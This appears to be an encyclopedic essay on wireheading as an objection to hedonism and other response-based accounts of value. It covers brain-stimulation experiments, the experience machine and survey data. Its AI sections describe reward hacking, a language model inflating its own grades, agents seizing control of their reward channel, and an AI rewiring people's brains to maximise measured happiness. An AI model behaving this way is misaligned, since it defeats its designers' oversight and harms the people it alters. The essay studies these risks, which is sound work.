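# Wireheading as an objection to defining human values by what people approve of or feel

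## What wireheading is and how values can be defined by human responses

Wireheading means producing a reward, a good feeling or approval directly, without the things that normally cause it. A meal with friends produces pleasure through taste, talk and affection, but a wire in the right part of the brain might produce the same pleasure, or a stronger one, without the meal or the friends. Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers care about this possibility because several accounts of human values make those values depend on how people react. On these accounts, a good life is one that feels good to the person living it, or one that the person approves of. The objection is that someone with a wire in the brain, or with standards that somebody else has rewritten, might feel better and approve more than anyone else alive. These accounts would then have to count that person's life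 as excellent, which many people find hard to accept.

### The rats behind the word

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's stories, including the 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, a wirehead is a person with an implant that stimulates the pleasure centres of the brain. Wireheads usually die because they neglect everything else. Niven had real experiments in mind. In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received a shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999). He and his colleague Peter Milner published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954).

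Later experiments let the rat work the switch. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a box with a pedal that sent a shock of at most half a second to the rat's brain. With the current off, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. With the current on and the electrode in the posterior hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, they commonly pressed it around 5,000 times an hour. The highest rate at any site was 7,000 an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate.

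To test whether this was just a compulsion brought on by a small box, Olds used a maze. Hungry rats learned it for brain stimulation almost as fast as other hungry rats learned it for food. To measure the strength of the drive, he made rats cross an electrified grid to reach the next stimulation. Well-fed rats endured far more painful foot shocks for it than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours endured for food.

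The effect depended heavily on where the electrode was placed. In an early survey of 76 sites, rats sought stimulation at 36 and avoided it at 11. Some rats also had enough after a while. One with an electrode further forward in the brain pressed 1,000 times an hour in one-hour sessions, but only 1,000 times in total when it had a whole day. Popular retellings, including one by AISafety.info, a website of introductions to AI safety, add that some rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. Olds describes rats that carried on for as long as their bodies allowed. In later experiments that offered food and stimulation together for a limited time each day, rats gave up food to the point of starvation.

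### Two human patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into the brains of psychiatric patients in 1950. His best-known subject, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy, depression and a history of drug abuse. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. The case is now notorious because one of Heath's aims was to make B-19, who was gay, heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes figures from Heath's 1972 paper on how often B-19 used a push-button device to stimulate the septal region of his brain. He did so 1,200 times in one three-hour period, 1,500 times on another occasion and 900 times on a third, and he protested whenever the staff took the device away. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual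 arousal.

The other case came about by accident. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus, which relays sensory signals, to treat chronic pain. She found that it also produced erotic sensations, which grew stronger if she ran it continuously at 75% of its maximum amplitude and added short bursts at full strength. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reproduces the clinical description. At the worst stage, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She tampered with the device to increase the current, and developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She continued despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At times she begged for limits on her access, but each time she demanded the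 device back after a short break. In the last two years that the report covers, her use of the device coincided with attacks of anxiety, a sense of unreality, compulsive water drinking and almost complete inactivity.

In both stories, the number of button presses shows only how strongly someone was driven to press, so it doesn't establish that they felt overwhelming pleasure.

### Liking and wanting

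The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes two things that the word "reward" can mean, liking and wanting. Liking is the pleasurable reaction to something while it is happening. Wanting is the pull towards a thing, which makes it grab attention and seem worth effort. The two usually occur together, but they depend on partly different brain systems, and experimenters can change one without changing the other.

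To separate liking from wanting, researchers need a measure of liking other than how hard an animal works. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) reviews the measure that Berridge's laboratory uses, which is facial reactions to taste. Newborn babies, apes and rats all lick their lips at a sweet taste, and rats gape and shake their heads at a bitter one. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used these reactions to test rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, one of the classic "pleasure centre" sites. During stimulation the rats ate at least four times as much as normal, but their faces showed no extra liking for sweetness and, if anything, some disgust. Conversely, when experimenters destroyed almost all of the dopamine neurons in the systems that drive wanting, leaving about 1% of the normal level, rats showed as much liking for sugar as before. People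 with Parkinson's disease, who have also lost much of their dopamine, still give normal ratings to sweet tastes.

Berridge and Kringelbach reexamined the human cases and doubt that most "pleasure electrodes" produced pleasure. They point out that Heath described B-19's pleasure but never quoted him as saying that the stimulation felt good. The stimulation made B-19 want sex more and want more stimulation, but it never served as a substitute for sex. Modern patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, close to Heath's sites, usually could not tell whether the current was on. When doctors switched it on for one patient, he noticed no change but remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen the cathedral and meant to go, which he did the next day.

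The record on B-19 remains disputed. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) claim that the patient reported pleasure and euphoria and that observers could see it. The BBC's *The science of addiction*, presenting Berridge's view, reports that Heath noticed the patient did not seem to enjoy the experience at all, which is hard to reconcile with what Heath published. Valenstein has accused Heath of working without controls and reading what he wanted into his data, so Heath's account does not settle much. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an earlier report on two other patients, concluded that people stimulate themselves at high rates "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response".

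The woman in the 1986 case is a better candidate for real pleasure, since the clinical description calls her response pleasurable and specifies the kind of sensation. But her pleading to have the device taken away and her later anxiety seem to fit better with wanting the stimulation more than she liked it. Asking such patients how they feel may not settle whether they feel pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that strong wanting alone can be mistaken for pleasure, perhaps even by the person who has it. They leave open whether some electrodes do produce true liking.

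The famous cases are therefore weaker evidence for the wireheading objection than they look. Someone who thinks only good feelings matter doesn't have to conclude that B-19 was doing very well, because nobody knows how good he felt. His case is a bigger problem for accounts based on what people want, because his button presses do show that he wanted the stimulation. But the objection only requires that it be possible to raise pleasure directly, even if no existing electrode does so, and evidence from rats supports this. Berridge and Kringelbach describe "hedonic hotspots", patches of brain about one cubic millimetre in size, where a tiny injection of an opioid drug can at least double a rat's liking reactions to sugar. The rat still has to taste the sugar, so the drug amplifies a pleasure rather than creating one, but it shows that an experimenter can increase pleasure itself by acting on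 the brain.

### Tampering with a machine's reward and tampering with people

In AI research, "wireheading" usually refers to a machine interfering with its own reward, the signal that trains it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) classes this as a special case of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. A wireheading system interferes with how its score is measured, rather than exploiting a badly chosen measure as an ordinary reward hacker does. When Africa and Ting used a small language model's grades for its own summaries as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while accuracy stayed near 0.05.

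Wireheading of people alters a human mind instead. An AI might do this, as in AISafety.info's example of a powerful AI with the goal "make humans happy" that pumps everyone full of heroin. That AI meets its goal literally by changing people, without touching its own reward signal. Keeping a system away from its own grades, which removed the incentive to inflate them in Africa and Ting's experiment, would therefore not protect people. Wireheading people also doesn't require an AI, as the woman with the thalamic electrode shows.

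The machine case is easy to diagnose because its designers wanted good summaries and chose a measurement that was supposed to track them, so anyone can compare the two and see that the measurement no longer does. With people, it is much less obvious what pleasure is supposed to track. If a person's pleasure is itself the purpose, rather than a sign of whether the purpose has been met, then a device that maximizes pleasure has not broken any connection between measurement and purpose. The wireheading objection applies to accounts that treat pleasure as the purpose in this way.

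### Definitions of value by a reaction

A response-based definition is a definition of value by a reaction people have, such as pleasure, approval or desire. Most such definitions fit one pattern:

> A future is good for a person to the extent that the person has response R to it in conditions C.

If R is pleasure, the result is hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. If R is desire, the result is desire theory, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. A desire can be fulfilled without the person ever finding out, so desire theory is not just a theory about feelings. R can also be approval, a judgement that may come with no particular feeling. The conditions C matter as much as the response. They might specify the person as they are now, as they would be once living in the future in question, or as they would be after learning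 all the facts and thinking carefully. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) makes similar distinctions within utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the most good overall: some utilitarians count feelings, others count everything a person cares about, and others count what the person would care about with more knowledge, experience and time to reflect.

Under a response-based definition, people's responses to a thing make it good, rather than being a way of noticing that it was already good. Humour works similarly. A joke is funny because it amuses people, and it would be odd to look for some further funniness in the joke that people detect when they laugh. On this view, friendship is good for people because they enjoy it or want it.

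One attraction of defining value by human responses is that it requires no mysterious facts about value. If goodness did not depend on anyone's reactions, philosophers would have to explain what it is, how people find out about it, and why it should move someone who does not care about it. Pleasure, approval and desire are ordinary psychological facts, and it is easy to see why people are moved by what they enjoy or want. The drawback is that value then changes whenever people's psychology changes, whatever causes the change.

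Another attraction of defining values by human responses is that it respects people's own view of their lives. Somebody who prefers a quiet village to a brilliant career is not making a mistake that a philosopher, a government or a machine may correct. This protects people well as long as it is clear which view is their own. That is less clear once a procedure has changed someone's view, because the judgements before and after the change both belong to them.

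Reactions can also be measured, at least roughly, whereas most theories of the good can't supply even a rough number. This matters to anyone who has to compare policies or give a machine a goal. Kringelbach and Berridge (2009) report the suggestion that asking people may be the best way to measure well-being, and they put the typical answer at 6 to 7 on a ten-point scale where 5 is neutral. Such answers are not perfectly reliable. Kringelbach and Berridge note in their 2015 review that two people may rate the same stimulus differently because one of them has been through childbirth or a severe injury and has a wider range of sensations to compare it with.

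### Four futures

We can compare the accounts using an invented example in which a person has to choose among four 40-year futures. Every year of each future has a score out of 10 for each of three responses. Feeling is how good that year feels, with 5 as neutral. Approval beforehand is the person's present judgement of the future, based on a description. Approval from within is their judgement once they are living in it.

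| Future | Feeling | Approval beforehand | Approval from within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| A drug | 10 for three years, then 1 | 2 | 8 for three years, then 2 |
| A permanent pleasure implant | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| A dull life, with standards altered to welcome it | 5 | 1 | 10 |

Ordinary life has the usual mixture of work, family, boredom and luck, and its feeling score is at the lower end of what people typically report. The drug feels marvellous for three years, but the person is miserable for the remaining 37 and comes to regret it. The implant never wears off. It produces liking and not just wanting, and somebody else keeps the person fed and healthy, so they avoid the ulcers and anxiety of the 1986 case. In the last future, a procedure changes what the person admires without affecting their pleasure, and they spend 40 flat, uneventful years that they sincerely regard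 as the best life anyone could have.

The two approval columns differ because the implant and the altered standards change the person doing the judging. Tomasik describes the same difference in machines. An AI that rates a change to itself by its existing standards will refuse to rewrite those standards so that they always return the top score, but an AI that rates the change by the standards it has afterwards can make the change and give itself that score. Robert Nozick's experience machine raises a related question about feeling. It is an imagined device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank, so those experiences can feel as good as they want.

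In this example, the person would choose the ordinary life if asked today. The life with the implant ranks first if we compare the lives by how they feel. If we compare them by how much the person would approve of each one while living it, the implant life and the dull life tie, and both rank above the ordinary one.

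## Why a category defined by good feelings includes wireheading

Hedonism is the simplest of the response-based definitions, and it's easy to see why the implant life does so well under it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A life is good for the person living it exactly to the extent that it feels good.
2. Some possible lives contain the strongest good feelings and none of the things that usually cause them.
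3. The definition in premise 1 contains no condition on what causes the feelings.
4. So those lives belong to the category of good lives, and no life ranks above them.

The definition plainly sets no condition on what causes good feelings, so anyone who accepts it has to resist the objection by denying that wireheaded lives are possible. Perhaps pleasure is always pleasure in something, such as a conversation, and a wire could not supply it on its own. The opioid experiments on rats fit this idea to some extent, since the drug only made sugar more pleasant. But this hardly helps the hedonist, because a permanent drip of sugar water, combined with the drug, would give a person something to take pleasure in and still leave out love, work and friendship. The objection also doesn't require a working device, because the definition covers every possible life, including those that nobody yet knows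 how to produce.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a theoretical paper about artificial agents, contains a mathematical version of the same argument. It considers an agent whose utility function, the rule that gives each state of the world a number for how good it is, simply returns the reward that the agent receives:

> u(s) = d(u′(s))

Here s is a state of the world, u′(s) is the reward that the state would normally generate, and d is any change to that reward before it reaches the agent. Without tampering, d leaves the reward unchanged. But tampering can fix the reward at 1, the maximum, whatever the state of the world. The agent's utility is then 1 even if u′(s) is 0, so no other action can give it more utility than tampering. An agent whose utility depends only on the rest of the world, and not on d, has no such incentive. In the human case, u′(s) is the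 pleasure that someone's circumstances would normally produce, and d is the effect of the implant. Hedonism counts the pleasure the person actually feels, which includes the implant's effect.

None of this refutes hedonism, because a hedonist can accept the conclusion, call life with the implant excellent, and try to explain away the intuitions against it. But someone who defines a good life purely by how it feels can't dismiss the implant example as a misunderstanding of that definition.

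### Belonging to the category and coming top of it

A definition can cover strange cases for years without doing harm if those cases don't arise. Suppose a health service compares two towns by asking residents how good they feel. A resident with a permanent pleasure implant would get a perfect score, but nobody in either town has one. The residents' pleasure comes from ordinary sources, so the results are probably sensible.

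The trouble starts when somebody uses the same definition to choose the best of all the futures they could bring about. They then need to know which life scores highest, and a single strange case can determine the answer. These are the totals for the four 40-year futures, with a second column that counts only how far each year is above or below the neutral score of 5:

| Future | Total feeling | Total relative to neutral |
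|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 240 | +40 |
| A drug | 67 | −133 |
| A permanent pleasure implant | 400 | +200 |
| A dull life, with standards altered to welcome it | 200 | 0 |

If the only options are the ordinary life and the drug, the ordinary life has the higher total feeling by a wide margin, and most people would want that answer. Adding the dull life doesn't change the choice, but adding the implant changes it to a life that the person rated 1 out of 10 when asked beforehand. Improving the ordinary life doesn't help much, because even if every year of it felt like a 9, its total would be 360, still below the implant's.

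Using the second column also changes which risks are worth taking. Relative to neutral, the implant life is worth five times as much as the ordinary life. Suppose an operation to install the implant has a 21% chance of success and a 79% chance of killing the patient painlessly, which counts as zero. Its expected score relative to neutral is 42, against 40 for the ordinary life, so someone who maximizes the second column should have the operation. Someone who maximizes the first column should refuse it, because its expected total is 84, against 240 for the ordinary life.

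The harm the definition does therefore depends on what its user can do. A doctor with ordinary tools can raise a patient's total good feeling by treating pain or loneliness, which is worth doing under almost any theory of a good life. Only someone who can rebuild brains could use the implant instead.

### Why examples do not settle the definition

In ordinary life, a good feeling and its object usually come together. A good evening with friends includes both pleasure and company, and a lonely evening often includes neither, so someone who has seen only evenings like these can't tell which one "good" refers to. A defender might say that "good feelings" is just shorthand for the feelings people have with friends, at work or over dinner, but more examples of this kind wouldn't make that clear.

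*Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?* uses mushrooms to explain the general problem. To find features that reliably separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, a person has to study both kinds. The deadly *Amanita bisporigera* grows among edible field mushrooms, and collectors can mistake young ones for the edible kind. Someone who had studied only edible mushrooms would have no reason to learn the feature that distinguishes the two.

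Ordinary life includes some pleasures that lack their usual object, such as the contentment of a man whose wife is secretly unfaithful. People disagree about how well his life is going, as we would expect if familiar examples hadn't settled the question. Drugs aren't a better test, because real drugs also bring hangovers, tolerance and neglect. Someone who cares only about pleasure over a lifetime and someone who cares about friendship will both advise against the drug in the table, but they disagree about the permanent implant, which nobody has ever had.

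Two AI researchers argued about a machine version of this problem in 2006. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and be hard-wired to treat it as their source of reward. In a draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence built this way would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

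In *Two draft papers*, a 2006 mailing-list thread about the chapter, Hibbard objected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley from a face.

Yudkowsky (2006), in the same thread, agreed that the AI could tell the two apart, but he thought Hibbard had missed the point. An AI can tell two pictures apart by noticing any difference between them, but classifying them also requires deciding which differences matter, and the pictures don't contain that information. He imagined training an AI on three human smiles, labelled positive, and 12 pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled negative. The AI is then given a new set that includes two human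 smiles and three tiny smileys. It could count just the two smiles as positive, or all five. Both classifications fit the training examples perfectly, and more computing power won't help the AI work out which one the trainers wanted.

Yudkowsky also used an old, possibly apocryphal story about an army neural network meant to detect camouflaged tanks. The photographers had taken their tank pictures on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect clouds. This looks stupid only to someone who wanted a tank detector, and a network that learned to find tanks would look just as stupid if the army had wanted to detect clouds.

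Hibbard answered that people agree about most classifications, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. He had already revised his design along these lines in 2004. One set of learning processes would recognize humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. Another would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for the happiness that the first set recognized. Yudkowsky thought the same problem remained, since tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could replace human agreement just as smileys had replaced smiles.

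Hibbard seems to have the better practical case on smileys. Everyone agrees that a molecular smiley isn't a happy person, so trainers could include some smileys in the training data as negative examples. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from what people write. A model that has learned how people use the word "happy" is unlikely to confuse a smiley with a person.

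But people agree much less about wireheading. A comment in *Seq Rerun Magical Categories*, a discussion thread about Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on the dispute, describes Bob, who takes regular doses of soma, the pleasure drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bob reports high satisfaction, lives as long as he otherwise would, and no longer chooses to leave his house. A machine that learned perfectly from how people use the word "happy" would find that they disagree about whether Bob is truly happy.

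An AI that learns how people classify things won't necessarily act accordingly, either. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people with antisocial personality disorder know about social norms but often use that knowledge to manipulate others. He expects an AI's knowledge of ethics to become part of its model of the world but not directly part of its utility function.

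By then Hibbard had conceded an error in his original proposal, though not the one Yudkowsky had alleged. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) accepts that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and he considers the smiley-face argument moot as a result. This is the problem that matters for hedonism, because the modified people are satisfied humans and an AI that classifies them as such is correct.

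### A message and what it refers to

Even if the trainers rated every situation correctly, their ratings would still have to reach the AI through some physical channel, which creates another ambiguity. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that learns its goal from the rewards people send it. If people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and in the paper's words, "no observation can refute that".

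Michael Cohen illustrates the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and the number is always right. A camera films the box, and a computer passes the number to an AI as its reward. From the AI's point of view, its past rewards could equal either the number on the box or the number the camera records. Both explanations fit as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. The AI can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which only the camera explanation predicts.

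Cohen concludes that a very advanced agent would try to take control of the number the camera sees, but only under certain assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It must plan rationally, including by testing hypotheses when the answer is worth knowing, and the tests must require little sacrifice. The box explanation must not seem far more plausible than the camera explanation from the start, and taking control must be possible. Cohen thinks a chess program would be an exception, because the hypothesis that it gets reward for winning is much simpler than one about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game and might be open to interference.

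To fix this, trainers could show the AI some examples with the paper in place and mark those rewards as not counting. They would need a way to mark them, such as pressing a button, and the AI could then suppose that its reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. That hypothesis also fits all the marked examples. It is more complicated, and Cohen leaves open whether trainers could add enough complications to stop an AI from considering it.

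In a human life, pleasure corresponds to the number the camera sees, and friends, health and work correspond to what the box measures. The comparison isn't exact, since a hedonist will say that pleasure doesn't measure anything beyond itself. But people's pursuit of pleasant things doesn't show that they value only the pleasure, because they would mostly behave the same way if they valued the things themselves. A hedonist therefore needs some other argument for defining human values by good feelings.

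One technical response is to define an AI's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations, as in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Such an AI gains nothing by covering its own camera. But if its goal is for people to feel good, it still has a reason to put electrodes in their brains, because their pleasure is part of the world and the electrodes really would increase it.

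### Whether training produces an agent that seeks reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner disputes the idea that systems trained with reward will generally end up seeking it. Reinforcement learning uses reward to strengthen whatever led to it. Suppose a robot gets reward for watering plants. Training strengthens its tendency to notice dry soil and fetch water, and may never produce any tendency to think about reward. If the robot later discovers the switch that triggers the reward, it might have no motive to press it. In a talk on what reward corresponds to in natural agents, de Font Reaulx distinguishes between reward as a signal that updates an agent and reward as something the agent tries to achieve. Turner argues that reward can update an agent without ever becoming its goal.

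Researchers disagree about how often this happens. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Turner thinks reward becomes the goal only under conditions too narrow to apply to future systems. In a reply the post also cites, the writer Gwern disagrees and says reward is the goal for a broad range of learning algorithms. Africa and Ting's small language model did learn to inflate its own grades, so training can produce the behaviour. But a system could learn to give high grades without aiming at reward, so the experiment doesn't show which view is right.

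If Turner is right, designers have less reason to fear that training an AI on human pleasure will make it try to maximize that pleasure. But the definition still gives the implant life a score of 400. An AI that came to care about friendship after being rewarded for people's pleasure would be welcome, but it would no longer be following the definition. A designer could also build a system that predicts the total feeling each plan would produce and carries out the plan with the highest total. Turner's argument doesn't apply to that system, because it doesn't need to learn its goal from reward.

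The argument may even count against hedonism as an account of what people value. If people came to care about their children, their work and their gardens because pleasure reinforced it, then they now care about more than pleasure.

### Four repairs

A defender of the definition could try to exclude the implant by adding a condition, such as counting only feelings that have normal causes. If "normal" means common, implants would become good for people once most people had one. A fixed list of today's common causes would avoid this, but it would include gloating and slot machines and leave out art forms that haven't been invented yet.

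"Normal" could instead refer to what pleasure evolved to do. Heylighen describes sensations such as taste as substitutes for natural selection, because they make an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. On this reading, the pleasure of sex with contraception wouldn't count, and the real standard of value would be survival and reproduction. Requiring a normal cause also wouldn't exclude all wireheading, because a surgeon might alter someone's brain so that sugar, clearly a normal cause of pleasure, tasted a hundred times better. This would be an extreme version of what the opioid injections did to rats.

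The idea of excluding artificial causes came up in the 2006 mailing-list thread. Hibbard had listed rules for a safer version of his AI. It would average happiness across people, so that it had no reason to create more people. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Robin Lee Powell, another list member, objected that an AI could follow all these rules by finding people's pleasure centres and leaving them switched on. The extra weight on unhappiness favours this plan, since people in permanent pleasure are never unhappy. Hibbard replied that there is a form of happiness other than drug-induced ecstasy.

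He is surely right about that, but being artificial isn't what makes the difference. Antidepressants and cochlear implants are artificial, and few people think the enjoyment they make possible is worthless. A brain tumour or a rare mutation might naturally cause lifelong bliss and leave the person just as cut off from friends and work as someone with a pleasure implant. A cochlear implant seems unobjectionable because it puts its wearer in touch with voices and music. Anyone who allows it for this reason is treating contact with the world as valuable in itself.

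Capping the feeling looks more promising at first because it doesn't mention causes at all. Suppose that a year can never count for more than 8, or for more than 6, however good it feels:

| Future | No cap | Cap at 8 | Cap at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| A drug | 67 | 61 | 55 |
| A permanent pleasure implant | 400 | 320 | 240 |
| A dull life, with standards altered to welcome it | 200 | 200 | 200 |

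With a cap of 6, the implant life only ties with the ordinary life. No cap can put the ordinary life ahead, because the implant life feels better in every year and capping both scores at the same level can't reverse their order. Even the tie depends on the ordinary life staying at 6, and real lives have ups and downs. If the ordinary life alternated between years at 3 and years at 9, its average would still be 6 but its capped total would fall to 180. Penalizing feelings above the cap wouldn't help for long, since the person could turn the implant down to 6. And if the defender picks 6 because that is how good an ordinary life feels, the defender has made the ordinary life the standard in advance.

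A cap reduces the incentive to wirehead, because someone whose life already reliably feels like a 6 gains nothing from surgery. But it may not eliminate that incentive. Cohen points out that an agent already almost certain of receiving its maximum reward can still improve its prospects by raising the probability from, say, 0.999999 to 0.9999999. The agent in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* had a reward capped at 1, and its best option was still to clamp the reward there.

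Hibbard's fuller answer to Powell was that people with their pleasure centres permanently switched on don't resemble the people we recognize as satisfied with their lives. Satisfied people are physically and socially active, and they have love, meaningful work and intelligent conversation. Requiring this resemblance excludes the implant life as described, but resemblance depends on which features are compared. The activity that produces pleasure in a wirehead's brain may closely resemble the activity in a happy person's brain, even if their days are very different. A defender who gives daily activities priority over brain activity must already believe that love, work and conversation matter apart from how they feel. Powell similarly objected that he would refrain from switching on anyone's pleasure centres because he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI cared only about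 what makes them happy.

Requiring resemblance also counts against people whose lives are good in unusual ways, such as a contented hermit. Hibbard wanted the AI to allow for change by continually relearning from people what satisfaction looks like. But if it had already altered some of those people, it would be learning partly from the altered ones.

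## The experience machine: what people choose and how hedonists reply

Hedonism ranks life with a pleasure implant above any ordinary life, but this counts against hedonism only if the ranking is wrong. Nozick gave the best-known argument that it is wrong. His experience machine offers more than the implant does, because it supplies a lifetime of apparent events along with the good feelings. If people have good reason to refuse even the machine, they probably have good reason to refuse the implant.

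### Nozick's reasons for refusing

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who stimulate the brain of a person in a tank, so that the person seems to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. Customers choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While in the tank, they believe that it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. Nozick expected readers to refuse, and inferred that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside.

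Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to enter the machine. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no fact about whether someone who had floated in a tank for years was brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine confines them to a world that people have made, with nothing deeper to discover.

Nozick thought that improving the machine would not remove the objection. He imagined a transformation machine that would first turn customers into whoever they wanted to be, and a result machine that would produce in the world any result they would have produced themselves. He was disturbed that all these devices would live people's lives for them.

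In a second version, from 1989, customers plug in for life and friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Nozick also made his question more precise. He asked whether life on the machine would be the best life possible, or tie for best, as it would if only feelings counted, rather than whether it would be better than a life of torture or whether an occasional session would do any harm. He added a case without a machine, in which someone takes pride in their art and never finds out that the critics snicker behind their back, their partner has secret affairs and their children detest them. Few parents would want that life for their child, however happy it felt.

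Nozick thinks contact with reality is important whether or not anyone wants it, and that people want it because it is important. Counting the people who refuse the machine can't prove this claim about value, just as the fact that most people value wealth doesn't prove that wealth is good in itself. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation may be that reality is good for them. The argument then depends on how many people refuse the machine, and why.

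### A pill for the joy of discovery

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) similarly argues against reducing all values to happiness. He describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and that real science wouldn't be able to compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them, which surprised Stock.

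An action can make someone happier without happiness being the only reason for it. Someone who takes ibuprofen to finish an essay also ends up in less pain, and may value both the relief and the finished essay. To reduce every value to happiness, a hedonist would have to show that happiness is the only result people care about, which is much harder than showing that it is the most important one.

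Yudkowsky also doesn't value things that nobody experiences, such as a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room where no one ever looks. He thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if somebody really discovers something and somebody takes joy in it. One way to model this is to score the discovery and the joy from 0 to 1 and multiply them. The pill then gets 0 because there is no discovery, whereas a hedonist who counts only the joy gives it 1. Yudkowsky's own wording is weaker than this model, since something can lack full value and still be worth having.

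His view also helps to explain why hedonism is tempting. If joy is a necessary part of everything good, then removing the joy always removes the value. This makes it easy to conclude that the value consisted only of joy, though something can be necessary for value without being sufficient for it.

He applies the same standard to whole futures. It would disturb him if people fell in love with mindless simulated characters, even if they never learned the truth. He also cares whether people reached a good state through their own efforts, so a hidden manipulator could make a future worse without anyone in it noticing. These are one person's values, and Stock evidently had different ones.

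### What people choose

For decades before researchers began asking people about Nozick's machine, philosophers mostly assumed that people would refuse it. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists 28 scholars who treated the thought experiment as a refutation of hedonism or of any theory on which only mental states matter.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along and could now unplug. He told 24 of them nothing about their real lives, told another 24 that they were really in a maximum security prison, and told the rest that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

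Weijers gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios. In one, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences. He must now choose one permanently, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to say which option was best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Seventy-nine students answered Nozick's original scenario and 77 answered this one.

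Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the machine with an "experience pill". Two other surveys recruited people online. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people a version of the Boris story in which both lives would be equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, offered 140 Americans a place in a machine that would be vastly more enjoyable than their lives. He made another 101 the same offer but told them their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own.

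| Survey | Situation | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | Nozick's original machine | 16% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Boris, whose time in the machine was happier | 55% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already in a machine, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already in a machine, really in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already in a machine, really rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven, 2018 | A machine | 29% |
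| Hindriks and Douven, 2018 | A pill | 53% |
| Rowland, 2017 | Boris, with equal happiness either way | 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | A personal machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | A personal machine, family and friends already in theirs | 68% |

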